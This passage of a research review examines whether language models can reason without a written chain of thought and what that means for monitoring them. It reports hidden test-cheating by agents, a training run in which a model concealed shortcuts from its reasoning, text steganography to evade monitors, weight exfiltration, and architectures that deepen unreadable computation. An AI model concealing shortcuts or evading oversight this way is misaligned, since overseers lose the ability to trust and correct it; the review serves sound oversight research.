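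Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, made a similar comparison at Apple on four puzzles of adjustable size. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 against its standard model V3. Each reply could use up to 64,000 tokens, and they took 25 samples at each puzzle size. They compared pass@k at equal total tokens, so the models with shorter replies got more attempts.

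On small puzzles, the non-thinking models did as well as the thinking models or better. The thinking models did better on medium puzzles, and every model scored close to zero on large ones. *AdaptThink* (2025) supports the small-puzzle result on other tasks. It found that thinking helped notably only on challenging problems, and that skipping it on simple ones could improve both accuracy and efficiency.

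The collapse on large puzzles drew more criticism. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river by boat, and six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three people. Lawsen also argued that models sometimes stop listing moves to keep a reply short, even though they could continue the list correctly. In a small trial, several models did very well on a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi when they could write a short program that prints the moves.

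In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also gave good evidence that output limits do not explain the remaining failures. Thinking models began to fail at seven or eight disks. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the 255 moves for eight disks take about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit. The first wrong move typically came around move 40, well before the list of moves became long.

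Lawsen's test shows that the models could write the method as a program, while the Apple test shows that they could not reliably carry it out move by move. Neither measures what a model does internally, because a model with thinking off still writes every move. The unsolvable puzzles separately distorted the comparison of modes, because both modes scored zero on them and so looked equally good.

### Formats the model did not train on

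Some reasoning models were not trained to answer with reasoning off, so testers improvise a way to turn it off. Ma and colleagues wrote a thinking block stating that the thinking was finished. *AdaptThink* left the block empty, and *TACLer* (2026) used a line, written as if by the model, stating that it can solve the problem directly. The training data of a model trained to think before every answer may not have included any of these openings. If the model does badly, the cause could be the missing reasoning or the unfamiliar opening.

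An unfamiliar opening might also make the off mode look better than it is, by leading the model to restart its reasoning in the visible reply. Testers can try several openings on the same questions and publish the score, reply length and rate of unusable replies for each. If the scores differ widely, none of them is a safe estimate of what the model can do without written reasoning. With an open model, testers could also fine-tune briefly on the answer format, using easy questions unrelated to the test, which would make the format familiar without teaching the task.

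The rule for scoring unusable replies can also create a gap if one mode produces more of them. Shojaee and colleagues kept only samples that followed the requested format, while *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted any reply without a boxed answer as wrong.

### One model or two

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a single model whose reasoning can be turned on or off, whereas R1 and V3 are two models that DeepSeek trained differently from the same base. A performance gap between R1 and V3 therefore includes the effects of anything else R1 learned in training, as well as the effect of written reasoning.

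To measure how much this matters, Wang and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 80,000 examples each. One was trained only on long reasoning, one only on short solutions, and the third on a mixture, so that it learned to switch between them.

| Training data | Mode tested | MATH500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning only | On | 86.7% | 4,341 |
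| Mixture | On | 86.1% | 4,539 |
| Mixture | Off | 77.4% | 2,971 |
| Short solutions only | Off | 53.1% | 430 |

Reasoning raises the score by 9 points in a comparison of the mixed model's two modes, and by 34 points in a comparison of the two separately trained copies. The mixed model did so well with reasoning off largely because it still wrote out much of its reasoning, in replies almost seven times as long as those of the copy trained on short solutions. Even that copy wrote 430 tokens on average, so its 53.1% is not a no-CoT score either.

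Training can also raise a model's score with reasoning mode off by leading it to write out reasoning in its replies anyway, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the model can do more without reasoning. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning while its reasoning mode was off, rewarding only correct final answers. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, but its average reply also grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" and "hmm" became ten times as common.

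Several experiments suggest that the model was largely recovering its old thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues identified eight directions in its activations that separate the original model's two modes. When they reset the trained model's activations along those directions to the original model's values, 75% of the gain disappeared. They also multiplied the weight changes from training by up to three, without further training. Accuracy rose as high as 72%, just below the 74% the original model scored with thinking on. At the strongest setting, about half of the replies contained the marker that closes a thinking block, although the model had never opened one.

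*TACLer* had suggested earlier in 2026 that this happens because a model trained only in non-thinking mode may make up for the missing thinking by writing more steps. Zhu and colleagues also traced the effect to the training signal. Among several replies to the same question, the ones that training favoured tended to look more like thinking-mode replies. A developer who reports a better off-mode score should therefore also report reply lengths before and after training, along with no-CoT scores on the same questions.

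Developers can separate the two modes more fully. Wang and colleagues shortened off-mode replies by using more training data, taking the examples for the two modes from different questions, and teaching the model to reason before teaching it to switch modes. Together with a larger share of off-mode examples, these changes cut the average off-mode reply on MATH500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens without lowering accuracy. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) separates the modes in the model's architecture, on the grounds that shared feedforward modules mix them up. The resulting model's off-mode replies were shorter and more accurate than those of ordinary hybrid models.

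Differences between the two modes are useful for users, but they make the effect of written steps harder to measure. If the modes use different weights, switching reasoning off also changes part of the network. The cleanest test of written steps keeps the model in one mode and lets it write out steps in only one of the two conditions.

The comparison is also harder when the system, rather than the tester, chooses whether to use reasoning. *HRBench* (2026), a benchmark of such systems, compares those in which the model decides from the prompt, a separate router decides, or the model changes mode partway through a reply. In all of them, a score with reasoning "on" includes some questions the model answered without reasoning. Testers should force the mode where they can, and otherwise record which mode each reply used.

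### Questions that hide the difference

If a model has memorised an answer, it will probably get the question right in either mode. When it has memorised a share q of the answers, the gap between the modes shrinks to (1 − q) times its true size. A model that gets 80% of new questions right with reasoning on and 40% with it off would score 86% and 58% if it had memorised 30% of the answers, so the gap would fall from 40 points to 28.

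Shojaee and colleagues found that, with equal budgets, thinking and non-thinking models did about equally well on MATH500. The thinking models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025, even though people had scored higher on the 2025 exam. Memorised answers to the older problems might have helped the non-thinking models keep up, but the researchers could not rule out that the newer problems need more reasoning. They therefore turned to puzzles, because a program can generate new ones at any size. For existing problems, Greenblatt's check of whether accuracy falls as difficulty rises can expose the worst cases of memorisation.

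Some questions need no reasoning even when they are new. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains, many of which test simple factual recall, where thinking brings little or no benefit. The average gap between reasoning on and off therefore depends on how many such questions a mixed benchmark contains, and testers should report results by type of question.

Scores near 0% or 100% leave little room for a difference. On MATH500, Wang and colleagues' copy trained on short solutions and their mixed model with reasoning off were 24 points apart. On the harder AIME 2024, they scored 2.3% and 5%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The AIME scores alone would suggest that mixed training hardly affects the off mode. Similarly, Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest tier even at maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces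 GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, so turning thinking off could not have lowered its score by 10 points.

Comparing odds instead of percentages corrects for part of this. Reasoning mode raised Qwen3-8B's score by 10 points on MATH500 and by 39 on AIME 2024, which makes the benefit look four times as large on AIME. The odds of a right answer rose by a factor of 2.7 on MATH500 and 5.5 on AIME, a benefit about twice as large. Odds become unreliable when a model gets only a handful of questions right or wrong, so testing at several levels of difficulty and plotting the scores across all of them is better.

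Equal scores with reasoning on and off are especially easy to misread when both are very low. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B, each with thinking on and off, notice impossible statistics in a source. None did in either mode. The study's main index differed by at most 0.03 between sources with valid numbers and sources with impossible ones. This shows that thinking did not lead the models to check the numbers. They might still have caught the errors if asked, so a prompt asking them to check would be a useful control.

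### Rankings that reverse

Turning reasoning on can change which of two models scores higher. In DuelLab's *Claude Opus 4.7 is the first Claude with a V-shaped effort curve*, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.6 by 72.6 to 64.3 with no reasoning effort but lost by 63.0 to 71.8 at medium effort. DuelLab, which runs a small independent benchmark, suggests that Anthropic may have cut the thinking budget at medium effort, but says this is speculation. Its chart also includes a no-reasoning score for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose reasoning users cannot turn off, so at least that label is doubtful.

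Reversals are still to be expected. A score with reasoning on depends on how long a chain of thought the model writes and how well it uses it, while a no-CoT score depends on what the model can do in a forward pass. Developers can improve one without the other. In another case where the newer model did not do more internally, Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5 on chained facts. A leaderboard of models with reasoning on therefore cannot show which would be hardest to monitor through a chain of thought. To find that out, testers need each model's no-CoT score on the same questions, using the prompt that works best for that model.

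### An invented example: splitting a 40-point gap

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 new mathematics questions. With reasoning on and a limit of 16,000 tokens, it gets 850 right. With reasoning off and an instruction to give only the answer, it gets 450 right. The 40-percentage-point gap could come from the written steps, the large token budget or replies in the wrong format, so the tester adds three control conditions.

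| Condition | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Reasoning on, up to 16,000 tokens | 850 |
| Reasoning on, up to 1,000 tokens, then a forced answer (control) | 730 |
| Reasoning off, answer only, unusable replies resampled (control) | 530 |
| Reasoning off, answer only, original run | 450 |
| Reasoning off, free reply, about 1,000 tokens on average (control) | 760 |

In the original answer-only run, 160 replies were unusable, mostly because the model began to explain and hit the output limit before giving an answer. The tester resamples these questions until each reply contains only an answer, and 80 of the 160 are correct. Format failures therefore account for 8 of the 40 points.

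Allowing 1,000 tokens of written reasoning instead of requiring an immediate answer adds 20 points, from 530 correct answers to 730. Raising the limit to 16,000 tokens adds another 12. The remaining 8 points of the difference come from format.

The free replies show that this split is not quite right. They used about as many tokens as the short reasoning condition but got 760 right instead of 730. The token limit probably cut the model off mid-reasoning in the short condition, as it did at 700 tokens in Ma and colleagues' results. If 760 is a fairer score for 1,000 tokens of writing, a short chain adds 23 points and the larger budget adds 9 more.

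The 1,000-token limit is also arbitrary. With a limit of 4,000, more of the gain would count as written steps and less as budget. Since a larger budget just allows more written steps, the firm result is that writing adds 32 points in total. The controls show how quickly that gain builds up.

In the same table, a user who switches reasoning off and lets the model reply freely loses only 9 points, rather than 40. To find out whether the model does more internally than another model, the tester would compare its score of 530 with the other model's score under the same answer-only conditions. Using the original 450 instead would make a model that solved 500 questions and always followed the format appear to be ahead.

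## What a depth limit says about the need for written reasoning

Developers who read a model's chain of thought to catch bad behaviour are relying on the model to write its plans down. Xu and colleagues offer their star-graph results as support for this practice. If a model cannot plan far ahead without writing, then a model with a complicated plan has to put that plan into text. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

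1. Models fail beyond a shallow depth when they must answer at once.
2. They fail because they lack the ability, not because testers have yet to find the right prompt or training.
3. The limit holds for other tasks as well as for star graphs.
4. Hard tasks therefore require written reasoning that people can read.

### How well the premises hold

The first premise has good support for ordinary transformers up to the spring of 2026. Even with solved examples, GPT-5.4 did no better than guessing at a planning depth of 8, while much smaller models solved depth 20 once they had learned to write out the route. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team at Tencent, reports a similar gap on other problems. In its Parity task, models must say whether a chosen digit appears an even or an odd number of times in a sequence. In its Cycle task, they must say whether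 two points in a graph lie on the same loop. Without written steps, models scored close to chance on both.

But what counts as "shallow" changes from year to year. GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon is far longer than that of any earlier model the UK AI Security Institute tested. Pachocki and colleagues also found that better text prediction improves no-CoT reasoning. Every developer works on improving text prediction, so models should be able to do more steps internally even if nobody changes the architecture.

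The second premise is the weakest. In its favour, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models as well as prompting them, and performance dropped from nearly perfect to chance when they trained models one step deeper. However, GPT-4o could trace some six-edge branches after training on depth 5 but not after training on depth 6, so it was the training that failed at depth 6. Xu and colleagues accept in their main text that deeper internal planning may be possible, but in their appendix they call writing reasoning out "a fundamental necessity", which their results do not show.

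For oversight, it makes little difference whether a model discovers a method unaided or a developer teaches it. Developers have a commercial reason to teach it, because a model that can do several written steps in one forward pass answers faster and uses fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues taught their small transformer to do this.

On the third premise, models also fail on chained facts beyond some depth, but that depth varies with the task. Astra, for example, could chain far fewer facts from memory than it could follow in a lookup test. Xu and colleagues treat star graphs as an easy case because each extra edge only repeats the same operation, so failure on them would be especially informative. They also concede that theorem proving and programming often contain local clues that star graphs lack. A model might use those clues to get further on a real task, so failing on star graphs does not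 imply failing elsewhere.

Theory gives the third premise some independent support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result about planning when actions have partly random outcomes. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve this problem in general, however wide it is. This limit doesn't apply to star graphs, where a transformer can merge edges in parallel and needs only logarithmic depth. The theory therefore implies that some planning must take many sequential steps, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 fails at depth 8.

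### From written reasoning to readable reasoning

Even if all three premises were true, they would not be enough to establish the conclusion, because a model that has to pass results through written tokens could still use those tokens in a way that nobody can follow. Korbak and colleagues address this with two separate claims, which they together call the externalized reasoning property. They claim that transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that people can understand this chain by default because models learn to write from human text.

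The second claim depends on training, because reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers does not push a model to keep its written reasoning legible. The evidence so far is fairly reassuring. In experiments by Emmons and colleagues (2025), models that needed a chain of thought to do a task had difficulty hiding what they were doing from a monitor. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that enough training aimed at evasion would eventually succeed, since a transformer can in principle hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

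A more immediate problem is that the harmful part of a task may be short. Suppose a coding agent has to make a program pass 20 tests. Finding the real fault might take fifty steps, most of which the agent has to write down. Cheating by making the program return the expected answers might take only two. The agent could discuss the fault at length and never mention its decision to cheat. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the chain of thought can contain only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part stays in the model's activations. A depth limit can at most bound how complicated the unwritten reasoning is.

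Some dangerous actions may not need long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think the most serious risks, such as a model copying its own weights off a company's servers, probably do need it, because they involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. They leave the question open, however, and expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models improve.

### Needing to write and tending to write

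Models often write out reasoning that they could have done internally. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish necessity, where a model cannot do the task without writing out its reasoning, from propensity, where it could but usually writes it out anyway. Reading the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour in both cases, but the difference matters when the chain contains nothing suspicious. If a plan needs written steps and none appear, the model probably isn't carrying out that plan. The absence of written steps is much weaker evidence when the model merely tends to write them, because training can change that tendency.

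Google found by accident that penalising a model's written reasoning can lead it to hide shortcuts. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the open mentions would have shown a large improvement and missed the rise in hidden shortcuts. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

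The case is strong evidence that a model that doesn't mention shortcuts may still be taking them. It is weaker evidence that models can carry out long plans without writing them down, because taking a shortcut may require only a step or two. The model could still write out the rest of its work. It became less likely to mention shortcuts, but the figures give no sign that it learned to do long computations internally.

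Ordinary training can also weaken the tendency. Pachocki and colleagues measured how well models can control what they write in their chains of thought, and found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. They call this control and the ability to solve problems without a chain of thought imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

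To find out whether a model needs to write on a given task, a tester has to stop it from writing and see whether it fails. Xu, Yu and colleagues tried a method that takes less computation. They let Qwen3-32B write five tokens of reasoning, then checked whether its activations already indicated an answer with high confidence. If so, they switched reasoning off and took the direct answer. With the stricter of two thresholds, they skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 1.2% of graduate-level science questions and none of the Parity problems, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method can identify some questions that don't need written steps, but it can't show that the rest do need them, because a model may be able to work out an answer that it hasn't started computing after five tokens.

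### What attention shows in the small transformer

A model's internals might help with the second premise by showing whether it has a method for the task. For their small star-graph transformer, Xu and colleagues used the share of attention that falls on the target's branch, which they call the backtracking ratio:

BR = A_on / (A_on + A_off)

A_on is the final position's attention to edges on that branch, summed over all layers, and A_off is the same sum for the other branches.

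At depth 4, where the transformer failed, the ratios were almost exactly the 1/k that even attention would give:

| Branches | Backtracking ratio at depth 4 | 1/k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Unlike the transformer's successes at depth 3 with three or more branches, this failure does not look like a correct search, even one that stopped one edge short. If the model had found the right branch but run out of layers, its attention should still have favoured that branch. This fits the view that the model never learned the method during training.

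However, the ratio cannot show how the successful models work. Because it adds up attention across all the layers, a model that attends to the whole branch at once gets the same score as one that moves along it edge by edge. Changing the attention and checking whether the answer changes would be a stronger test.

### Preparing a word and searching for a route

Researchers also use "planning" to describe a model preparing a word before writing it. In a 2025 experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and by default it ended the second line with "like a starving rabbit". When the experimenters suppressed its internal features for "rabbit", it wrote "a powerful habit" instead, so those features had influenced the ending. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this case to distinguish planning from improvisation.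 A planning model chooses the rhyme first and builds the line around it, while an improvising model writes the line word by word and chooses a rhyme only at the end.

A model can contain traces of a future word without having planned it. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, for example, the next number is predictable, but the model doesn't need to plan ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes places in a model where researchers can read the coming rhyme from places that control it. To test for control, researchers replace the activations at one place with those from a run leading to a different rhyme. If the ending changes to match that run, the place helps determine the rhyme.

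*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model counts as planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce both a later word and earlier words that make the later one fit. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls these conditions forward and backward planning and tests for them in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", the model has to represent "accountant" before it writes the article.

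The model with 14 billion weights chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, the larger models got worse at choosing "an". Multiplying those features by five made the models much better on examples they had failed. The effect was far weaker when the rest of the network could not respond to the change, so the features seem to work through later steps rather than just favouring "an" directly.

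Results for rhymes were more mixed. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach than the original words did, so the models had prepared the sound without building the line around it. Models of similar size also differ. *What's the plan?* (2026) found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that was active for words rhyming with "night" and also at the line break, where the model could prepare the next rhyme. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at the line break.

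None of this requires a long search. To choose "an", a model has to recall one word and apply one rule of grammar, whereas finding the answer on a star graph of depth 7 requires connecting six edges. The rhyme experiments are therefore compatible with a low limit on planning depth, and a model that fails on deep graphs may still plan its words in advance. For oversight, the experiments show that a model can hold a simple goal internally and shape its text to suit that goal, but not that it can work out a complicated way of reaching it.

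### Looking ahead while writing

Xu, Yu and colleagues asked how much of a chain of thought a model has worked out before writing it. They trained small add-on networks to predict the final answer from the model's activations at each point in the chain, and applied them to 12 kinds of task. On Parity, the model wrote a running count as it went through the digits. These are the results for a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the tasks:

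| Point in the chain | Probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|
| Three digits left | 0.49 |
| Two digits left | 0.51 |
| One digit left | 0.51 |
| Last digit counted | 0.97 |

Even with one digit left, the activations contained no information about the answer. Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern. Xu, Yu and colleagues conclude that models have a "myopic" planning horizon and mostly work out each step as they reach it.

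This is good evidence of what models do when they are free to write, but it is little evidence of what they could do without writing. When the text already contains the count so far and only one digit is left, the answer takes one easy step, which a model of this size can surely do. It probably doesn't do that step earlier because there is no benefit in doing so.

The results on easier tasks point the same way. On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, activations early in the chain of thought contained a rough signal of the answer, but it was less accurate than the answers the same model gave when it had to reply at once. Activations during a chain of thought therefore understate what the model can compute without one. The short horizon reflects a tendency to leave work for later tokens, which a developer could weaken by rewarding shorter chains.

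### An upper bound from the architecture

A prompted depth score gives only a lower bound on what a model can do without written reasoning, but the case for reading chains of thought depends on an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive one from the model's architecture. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation between two points that people can read, such as one written token and the next.

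The depth calculation starts by breaking a network down into simple operations on one or two numbers. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must happen in sequence. In a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output, the first hidden layer multiplies and applies an activation function, which takes 2 operations in sequence. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the activation function, which takes 4. The output multiplies and adds in two rounds, which takes 3. The network does 24 multiplications, but most happen side by side, so the depth is only 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

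Formally, the depth of a function f is

Depth(f) = min over circuits C of ( max over paths P in C of length(P) )

where C can be any circuit that computes f and has a reasonable size. Without the size limit, an enormous table of every possible input and answer would count as a shallow circuit. Finding the shallowest circuit is usually infeasible, but any circuit that computes f gives an upper bound. For Google's Gemma 3 models at full context length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate bounds from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

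The result depends on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave partly to judgement. Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, propose a fixed rule under which a token is readable if the model first learned to use it by imitating text or other human-readable media, and if later training has not turned it into a code for the model's internal states. Anyone who knows the design can apply this rule before training begins, but a chain of thought still counts as readable if it gradually turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning. A low score therefore means that unwritten computation is limited, but it does not guarantee that people can follow what the model writes.

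For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ L × ( 4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17 )

L is the number of layers, D the length of the model's vectors and T the number of tokens, with each logarithm rounded up. Qwen 3-32B has 64 layers and vectors of 5,120 numbers. With a prompt of 1,024 tokens, each layer adds 52 + 10 + 17 = 79 operations, so the whole model has a depth of 64 × 79 = 5,056.

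To compare this with star graphs, suppose that the model backtracks from the target and that each lookup takes one layer:

| Qwen 3-32B | Lookups | Operations in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Best prompted result, depth 4 | 3 | 237 |
| After training on depth 5, some success at depth 8 | 7 | 553 |
| Upper bound from the architecture | 64 | 5,056 |

The upper bound is about 21 times the prompted result. Fine-tuning more than doubled the depth the model demonstrably reached, although its architecture and therefore its upper bound stayed the same. If a lookup takes five layers, seven lookups use 35 of the 64 layers and most of the gap disappears. If the model instead merges edges in parallel, 20 rounds would be enough for a branch of a million edges, far longer than any prompt could hold. The star-graph scores are compatible with both cases, so they don't show whether the model is close to its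 limit or has used only a small part of its capacity.

### Designs that raise the bound

For ordinary transformers, the upper bound on depth grows slowly. Redwood Research found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if a closed one had more than twice that. Other designs can raise the bound much faster. Running all the layers of Qwen 3-32B twice per token would double its depth to 10,112. If the model instead fed its final vector back to the first layer for 1,000 steps without writing a token, as Meta's COCONUT does on a smaller scale, its depth would be about five million. A model that could store internal vectors from one conversation and build on them in the next would have no fixed bound.

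Some looped models can gain depth through the memory they use for attention. A transformer stores vectors from earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In a looped model, each loop normally has its own store, so the first loop at a new token reads only what the first loop produced at earlier tokens. The longest chain of unwritten computation is then limited to the loops for one token, however many tokens the model writes.

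Huginn, a looped research model from 2025, can save memory by sharing these stores. With ten loops and five stores, the sixth loop overwrites what the first one saved. When the model moves on to the next token, its first loop reads the previous token's result from loop six. A late result therefore reaches an early stage of the computation without passing through a written token. Each further token can extend this chain of computation by about five loops, so after 1,000 tokens it could be about 5,000 loops long instead of ten, even if the tokens are meaningless filler.

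This undermines the claim that written tokens are the only way to return information to an early layer, though the claim holds for ordinary transformers. A no-CoT test could also miss the extra depth. If the software processes the prompt in parallel, that depth builds up only as the model writes, and the test requires an immediate answer. To detect it, testers would have to let the model write irrelevant text before answering and check whether this improves its answers more than putting filler in the prompt does.

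It is unclear whether any of this applies to Astra. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a technique that improved the model's performance also makes it reveal less of its thinking. Redwood Research says Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than OpenAI's earlier models. It considers a deeper architecture a plausible contributor, but this is not established. OpenAI says Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would be reassuring if it covered a whole reply, but if it covers only a single token, it does not rule out a chain of computation that grows from one token to the next.

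A paper by Korbak and colleagues asked developers to weigh the loss of a readable chain of thought before adopting a new architecture, and to document the decision if they released the model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-authored that paper. Redwood Research now wants companies to publish the opaque serial depth of their models. For a looped model, the figure would have to cover the longest reply the model can write and account for any shared stores.
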